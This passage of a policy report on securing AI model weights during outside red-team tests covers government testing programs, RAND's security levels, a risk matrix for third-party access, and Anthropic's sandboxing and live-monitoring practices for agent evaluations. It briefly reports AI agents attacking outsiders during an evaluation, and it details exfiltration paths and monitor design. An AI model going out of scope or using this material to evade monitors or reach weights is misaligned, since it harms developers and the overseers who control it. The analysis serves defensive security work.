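The Federal Records Act forbids US agencies to destroy records except under a schedule, approved by the National Archives, that sets how long each type of record must be kept. A government tester therefore cannot promise to delete a report after 30 days if the schedule requires three years. The developer should ask which schedule applies before the test, while it can still refuse or limit what the team collects.

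Freedom of information requests are probably a smaller danger. US agencies can withhold classified material and confidential business information, although a court may have to decide whether a document qualifies. A report withheld from the public can still be stolen.

A developer can reduce the number of government records by having the testers examine evidence on its own machines. Whether something is an agency record depends largely on whether the agency created or obtained it and controls it. A log that never leaves the developer therefore has a good chance of not counting as an agency record, but the testers' own notes and final report probably do count, wherever they write them.

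### Plans for AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Most government testing of AI companies examines their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 it also tested the security of a product, ChatGPT Agent, and found two flaws that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The ChatGPT Agent test was closer to a test of the developer's defences, but it did not include an attack on the systems that hold the weights.

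The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on June 2, directs the NSA to lead a secret process for measuring how well models can hack. The agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, and that the agency may not tell them about it.

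The order requires "appropriate" protection against insiders and for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, but it doesn't mention deletion. It also doesn't specify whether access means sending requests to a model or receiving a copy of its weights. The difference matters because a government copy could also be stolen. The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

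The detailed terms may improve on the order. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) says a separate framework is expected to set rules on confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure. But according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), the administration does not plan to publish it, and only a handful of companies attended the briefing. A smaller developer may have to decide whether to take part before it knows how long the government will keep its data.

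Three days after the order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) came closer to covering tests of weight security. It told the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to form partnerships with willing companies by early October. The partnerships may include joint "AI red-team exercises", help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. The memorandum does not define the exercises, which could mean attacking a developer's network or only prompting its models to misbehave. Its public text has no rules on storing, sharing or deleting what the teams learn, though it calls for a classified annex.

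The same memorandum directs intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information about foreign AI technologies. A developer outside the United States would have to consider that before admitting an American team. US developers have a different worry, because their own government can also act against them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models. The report also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could become a target for attackers.

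Under a draft bill in Congress, summarised by Rep. Trahan's office in *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, CAISI would instead license independent organisations to audit large AI developers, including how they protect weights. Developers would have to give these auditors enough access to company materials to do their work. The audit reports would go to CAISI and to any state attorneys general who chose to receive them.

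| Text | What outsiders would examine | Storage and sharing | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | How well models can hack | Confidentiality and security terms, in an unpublished framework | Not mentioned |
| NSPM-11, June 5 | Possibly the developer's defences | No public rules | Not mentioned |
| Draft bill | The developer's safety and security practices | Reports to CAISI and any state attorney general who opts in | Not mentioned in the summary |

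If ten attorneys general opted in, each report would have 13 holders, including the auditor, CAISI and the developer. With the same invented 2% chance of theft per holder per year, the chance that somebody steals a given report within a year would be about 23%. An audit report doesn't need to explain how to reach the weights, and the bill should ensure that the copies sent to the states don't.

OpenAI signed a voluntary memorandum with the British government in July 2025, promising to share more technical information with AISI. The memorandum does not provide for government attacks on OpenAI's network. AISI has useful experience of testing models, but its agents attacked outsiders during an evaluation in July 2026, so a developer should examine AISI's equipment as carefully as it would a contractor's.

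### Who should hold the evidence

The argument for letting the state keep proof is that developers have reasons to play down what testers find. A company that learns an outsider could have copied its newest model may be about to raise money, sign a large customer or release that model. If it holds the only record, it can call the finding minor, delay the repair or deny that the testers got far enough to copy the model. The 2012 military audit found that organisations had neglected repairs even though they had no investors to reassure.

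A government that keeps its testers' findings can also help other companies. If testers get into two AI developers through the same brand of storage system, they can spot a pattern that none of the developers could see alone and warn a third developer that uses the system.

| Design | Protection against theft | Protection against a buried finding |
|---|---|---|
| Testers work only on the company's premises | Strong, apart from what they remember | Weak, unless they may report what they saw |
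| The company keeps all the evidence | Strong, because there is no second store | Weak |
| The state keeps a classified summary | Depends on how much detail it includes | Strong |
| An independent body keeps the evidence | Weaker, because it adds a store | Strong, if the company does not control that body |

Working on the company's premises is sensible in any case, but an agency may refuse to use its best methods in a building where it doesn't control the cameras and logs. The developer would then get a safer but less realistic test. This matters little for most of the exercise, because a team that can get in with ordinary methods doesn't need secret ones.

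Storing the reports centrally affects both the chance of a theft and how much a thief gets. Suppose five developers each keep their own report, and each store has an independent 2% chance of theft in a year. The chance that at least one report is stolen is 9.6%, and the chance that all five are stolen is about three in a billion. If the state kept the only copies in one equally secure place, the chance of losing any report would fall to 2%, but a thief would get all five at once. In practice the developers need their own reports to make repairs, so the state's store would add to the existing risk, and it would also attract more capable thieves.

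An independent body might avoid some of the conflicts of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The proposal concerns tests of models, but these centres could also hold evidence from security tests. They would be less independent of the government, because federal agencies sponsor them. The auditors in the draft bill would be less independent of developers, because each developer would hire its own.

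The company should probably keep the details of the test, and the state a short summary. The summary would give the date, whether the testers could have read the weights, how serious the failure was, and when a second test confirmed the repair. It would leave out machine names, passwords and the route the testers took. The testers should write it before they discuss the findings with the company's management, so that nobody can negotiate the result. They should also include a hash of the full report to expose any later changes to it.

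To guard against the company destroying the report, an independent body could hold an encrypted copy while the state holds the key. If each had a 2% chance of theft per year and the thefts were independent, the chance of a thief getting both in the same year would be 0.04%. The independent body and the state would each need to destroy their part once the company has made the repairs and the retention period has ended.

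The agency that receives the summary should preferably not be one that conducts espionage or buys AI models. The NSA could lend its testers while CAISI keeps the summaries. Agencies can pass documents to each other, so this separation depends on the agreement behind it. Both the executive order and the memorandum state that they give companies no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that wants limits on what the government keeps will have to get them into a contract before the testers arrive.

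## Rules and agreements for outsiders who test AI developers

A developer drafting a contract with outside testers can borrow from several documents about AI, but most of them cover outsiders who examine a model. Outsiders who attack the company to test its security need different rules. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights comes closest, because it recommends such attacks and describes who should carry them out. RAND offers its five security levels as a rough guide rather than a standard, so a developer can adopt them in part.

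### RAND's advice on red teams

Each level aims to stop a stronger kind of thief, and the tests become more demanding as the levels rise.

| Level | Thief to withstand | Tests that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | The developer's own staff look for flaws at least once a year |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | An accredited outside firm tests the system before anyone calls it secure; a bug bounty programme |
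| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff test continuously; a well-funded elite outside team gets code and employee credentials; testers also attack the buildings |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | The outside team has a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services; people and software keep trying to get data out from beside the weights |
| 5 | The top priorities of the strongest states | A dedicated team searches for flaws that nobody else knows about |

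From level 3 up, testers need a lot of access, partly because RAND wants independent layers of defence around the weights. It asks for two layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, and each should hold even if all the others have failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if any layer fails.

The natural way to test one layer of security is to start the testers where a thief would be after defeating the others. Suppose there are four layers and each independently stops nine intruders in ten. An ordinary intruder has one chance in 10,000 of getting through all four, but someone who takes over the testers' starting position has one chance in ten. A developer can test the layers on a replica to avoid creating such a position around the real weights.

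RAND also wants fewer people to have access to the weights. Some of the experts it consulted thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. At level 3, besides the 20 people who may copy the weights, RAND would let up to 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Up to 100 could run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts how much data comes out.

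If outside testers have any access to the real weights, they fit best in the last group. RAND's example of such a system releases 400 kilobytes an hour. Over the twelve weeks of attack in the invented engagement, that adds up to about 0.8 gigabytes, or 0.04% of the two-terabyte model. But the testers' job is to defeat the restriction, so they should try to do so first with random numbers instead of the weights.

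RAND's ban on third parties near the weights takes effect at level 4, but RAND also wants a red team to attack the physical security of the systems that hold the weights. Outside testers who succeed would enter a room that is closed to outsiders. RAND does not say how to resolve this conflict. The testers could stop at the last door and let an employee try it.

RAND's automated test at level 4 checks that the isolation works by running software beside the weights that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a server on the internet. Because this software behaves much like an implant, the developer should own the server, and the software should be unable to accept commands, so that a failure of the isolation doesn't give a stranger a way in.

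RAND's red-team advice covers who the testers should be and what they should be given, but sets no rules for what they must protect, return or delete. A general rule at level 3 partly fills this gap by requiring any supplier whose staff could see sensitive material, including a testing firm, to match the developer's own security. Few small firms could meet the rule in full, since level 3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people. This is another reason to keep the evidence on the developer's own servers.

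### Testers who see code and screens

Testers who never access the weights can still learn how the developer makes its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend RAND's security levels to this kind of know-how, report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, someone who learned all of one year's improvements could get the same performance with about a third of the computing power, though a tester would probably learn only fragments of them.

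The routes the report adds for know-how include shoulder surfing, which means reading someone else's screen in person. It cites a 2016 experiment in which authorised hackers tried to collect sensitive information by sight at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and 49% of attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment was not about AI methods, but a tester who talks their way past an AI developer's front desk will also pass employees' screens.

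Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access to a company's code may show people material they have no permission to see. A tester with an ordinary employee account could ask the assistant how the training code works. The developer needs to know whether a dishonest employee could do this, but it can find out by planting a fictional training method in the code and having the tester ask about that instead.

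The report's main remedy is to divide know-how into compartments, so that each person learns only the part they need. At level 3, people sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. At level 4, each compartment also gets its own security assessment and red-team exercise.

If the same outsiders tested every compartment, they might learn more than almost any employee. Separate teams would avoid this, but they would cost more and could miss attacks that combine weaknesses in several compartments. One of the developer's employees could compare the teams' findings, but at level 5 this would break the rules, because nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments.

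### The Access–Risk Matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to match each kind of outside access to the risks it creates. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI developers. Google supported the project.

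The resulting table, called the Access–Risk Matrix, has eight rows for kinds of access and eight columns for things that could go wrong. The kinds of access are sending requests to the model, reading its internals (including the weights), changing those internals, and seeing its settings, training data, evaluation results, connected tools, or servers. A risk is high if the attack would be much harder without that kind of access, medium if the access clearly helps, and low if it helps only indirectly.

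The row for servers and other computing infrastructure has a rating in every column.

| What could go wrong | Rating | Example in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | Working out secrets from signals that the servers leak |
| Rebuilding its capabilities | Low | Learning what hardware it needs |
| Tampering with the model | Medium | Changing the software that delivers its answers |
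| Bypassing its safeguards | Low | Going around controls in the application |
| Harmful use | Medium | Hijacking the servers to run the model at scale |
| Accidental exposure | Medium | A wrong setting that opens a server to outsiders |
| Stolen credentials | High | Theft of logins for the servers |
| Access that outlasts its purpose | High | A foothold that is hard to detect and revoke |

The two high ratings fit a test of weight security, but the medium rating for theft seems too low. A server usually has to hold usable weights in memory to answer requests, so a tester who gains administrator access may be able to copy them. That risk is high by the paper's definition. A medium rating may suit an evaluator who only reads the server's configuration, which the same row also covers. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect users to adjust them.

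For each risk, the paper lists technical, procedural and contractual controls. The developer is responsible for the technical controls and shares responsibility for the contractual ones with the evaluator. The paper recommends countering stolen credentials with hardware security keys and an assessment of the evaluator's own security before access begins. It recommends countering lasting access with credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for the end of the work and a search for dormant accounts. In the invented engagement, these controls would probably catch the forgotten administrator account, but they could easily miss the implant on the machine that was away for repair because they mostly concern accounts.

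The paper recommends three protections against theft of the model: environments that block exports, logs of every session, and a contractual duty to destroy data. It also recommends that evaluators have rules for storing, sending and keeping transcripts of their work, but does not suggest how long evaluators may keep them.

The examples behind the categories vary in strength. For access that outlasts its purpose, the paper cites a contractor's folder of guidance for work on Anthropic's models, which anyone could open. The paper acknowledges that this was due to a wrong setting, and there was no evidence of misuse. The example for accidental exposure is much stronger because it involved model weights. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the complete weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The researchers weren't testing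 Meta's defences, but the leak shows why a developer should let outsiders work on its own systems instead of sending them a copy of the model.

Hurel and colleagues consider only evaluation companies and independent researchers and explicitly exclude government regulators and law enforcement. A state is more likely than a company to refuse the contractual controls, especially a fixed date for destroying data. A developer that applies the matrix to a government team should therefore rely more on the technical controls, which work even if the testers cannot sign the contract.

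The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also contains terms for outsiders. According to Hurel and colleagues, developers who sign it promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internals where appropriate. The code does not define how much access is appropriate. These terms concern evaluations of models, but they could increase the number of outsiders who get close to the weights. A security test of the developer should therefore cover whatever systems those evaluators use.

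### Anthropic's terms for its partners

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, sets them out:

- **Isolation.** The model runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the sandbox.
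- **Checks before a run.** Partners verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. They also have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and with orders to stop and report if it finds one. They confirm that the exercise is possible to solve.
- **Explicit scope.** Every set of instructions names the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

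For evaluations that need the internet, Anthropic works out with the partner whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic says it follows these practices itself and has resumed outside cyber evaluations with them in place. It does not say how it checks that partners comply.

Full isolation would defeat the purpose of a red team that has to attack the developer's real network, but keeping credentials away from its AI agent would still help. The agent could send its requests through a gateway that adds the credentials. Anyone who hijacked the agent could then use its access only while the gateway was running, and would have no credentials to steal.

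A security test of a developer has no full equivalent of the check that an exercise is solvable, because the developer hopes that reaching the weights is impossible. The developer can at least confirm that the planted file is in the location given in the testers' instructions. Before the attack starts, the control team can also start a harmless implant and shut it down to check that it can stop the test.

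Explicit scope would help most when the testers are AI agents, and Anthropic advises phrasing limits as orders rather than descriptions. An agent told that the backup store is offline may, on finding it reachable, conclude that it has found something else. The order "Do not open the backup store" would still apply in that case.

Live monitoring would also help, as long as only the control team sees the results. Otherwise the defenders would learn about the test. Software can block a forbidden command from an AI agent before it runs, but when human testers use their own tools, the control team will often see the command only afterwards. The monitor's records need the same protection as the final report.

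Anthropic's changes to its own systems would matter more for protecting the weights. In early April 2026, before the incidents came to light, it began a company-wide security effort that included reducing the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It gives no figures for how many accounts lost access or how many still have it, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the cut.

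Standing access to the weights works at any hour, whether or not the holder needs it. If employees get access only for a particular task, a tester who captures one of their accounts usually can't use it to open the weights. A forgotten account is less dangerous for the same reason.

Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This would stop an ordinary implant there from reaching its command server. Testers should first look for a way around the block, because a real attacker could use any exception made for the test. Any exception they need should allow traffic only to a server the developer controls.

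### A checklist for the six paths

The table compares the three documents that cover outsiders' access in the most detail. It leaves out Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' report, the security chapter of the EU code, and the published frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which may have rules that these three lack. A dash means the document has no specific rule for that path.

| Path to the weights | RAND | Hurel and colleagues | Anthropic | Missing from all three |
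|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer hands over | Wide access around the weights, few people near them | Only the access needed, with an end date | Written scope, keys outside the sandbox | No major gap |
| The testers' command channel | General limits on outgoing data | — | No outside connections by default | Security of the testers' relays and implants |
| Copies that testers gather | Approval for each full copy | Environments that block exports | — | What testers may copy as proof |
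| Real alarms during a test | General monitoring | Duty to report incidents | Alerts when a test goes out of bounds | How to tell a real attack from the test |
| What stays behind | Software checked against a reference copy | Expiring credentials, search for dormant accounts | — | Who removes implants and who confirms it |
| Reports and proof kept elsewhere | Details of the defences treated as sensitive from level 4 | Secure storage, duty to destroy data | — | A deadline for deletion |

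The rules have the largest gaps where testers behave most like real attackers. An evaluator who studies a model has no reason to install an implant or set off alarms in the developer's network, so rules for evaluators needn't cover either. RAND expects testers to attack the network, but leaves the developer and the testers to decide how to carry out the attack.

A private contract may contain rules that the developer has not published. In March 2026, a METR staff member had substantial access to Anthropic's internal systems for an exercise, and colleagues at METR saw only a redacted version of the report. Anthropic's published practices for partners do not mention redaction.

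Developers could publish some terms of their private agreements with testers without helping a thief. For example, publishing a tester's promise to delete evidence within 30 days would reveal nothing about the network, and other developers could copy the term. Developers should keep secret how they distinguish alarms set off by testers from real ones, because an attacker who knew the method could pass for a tester.
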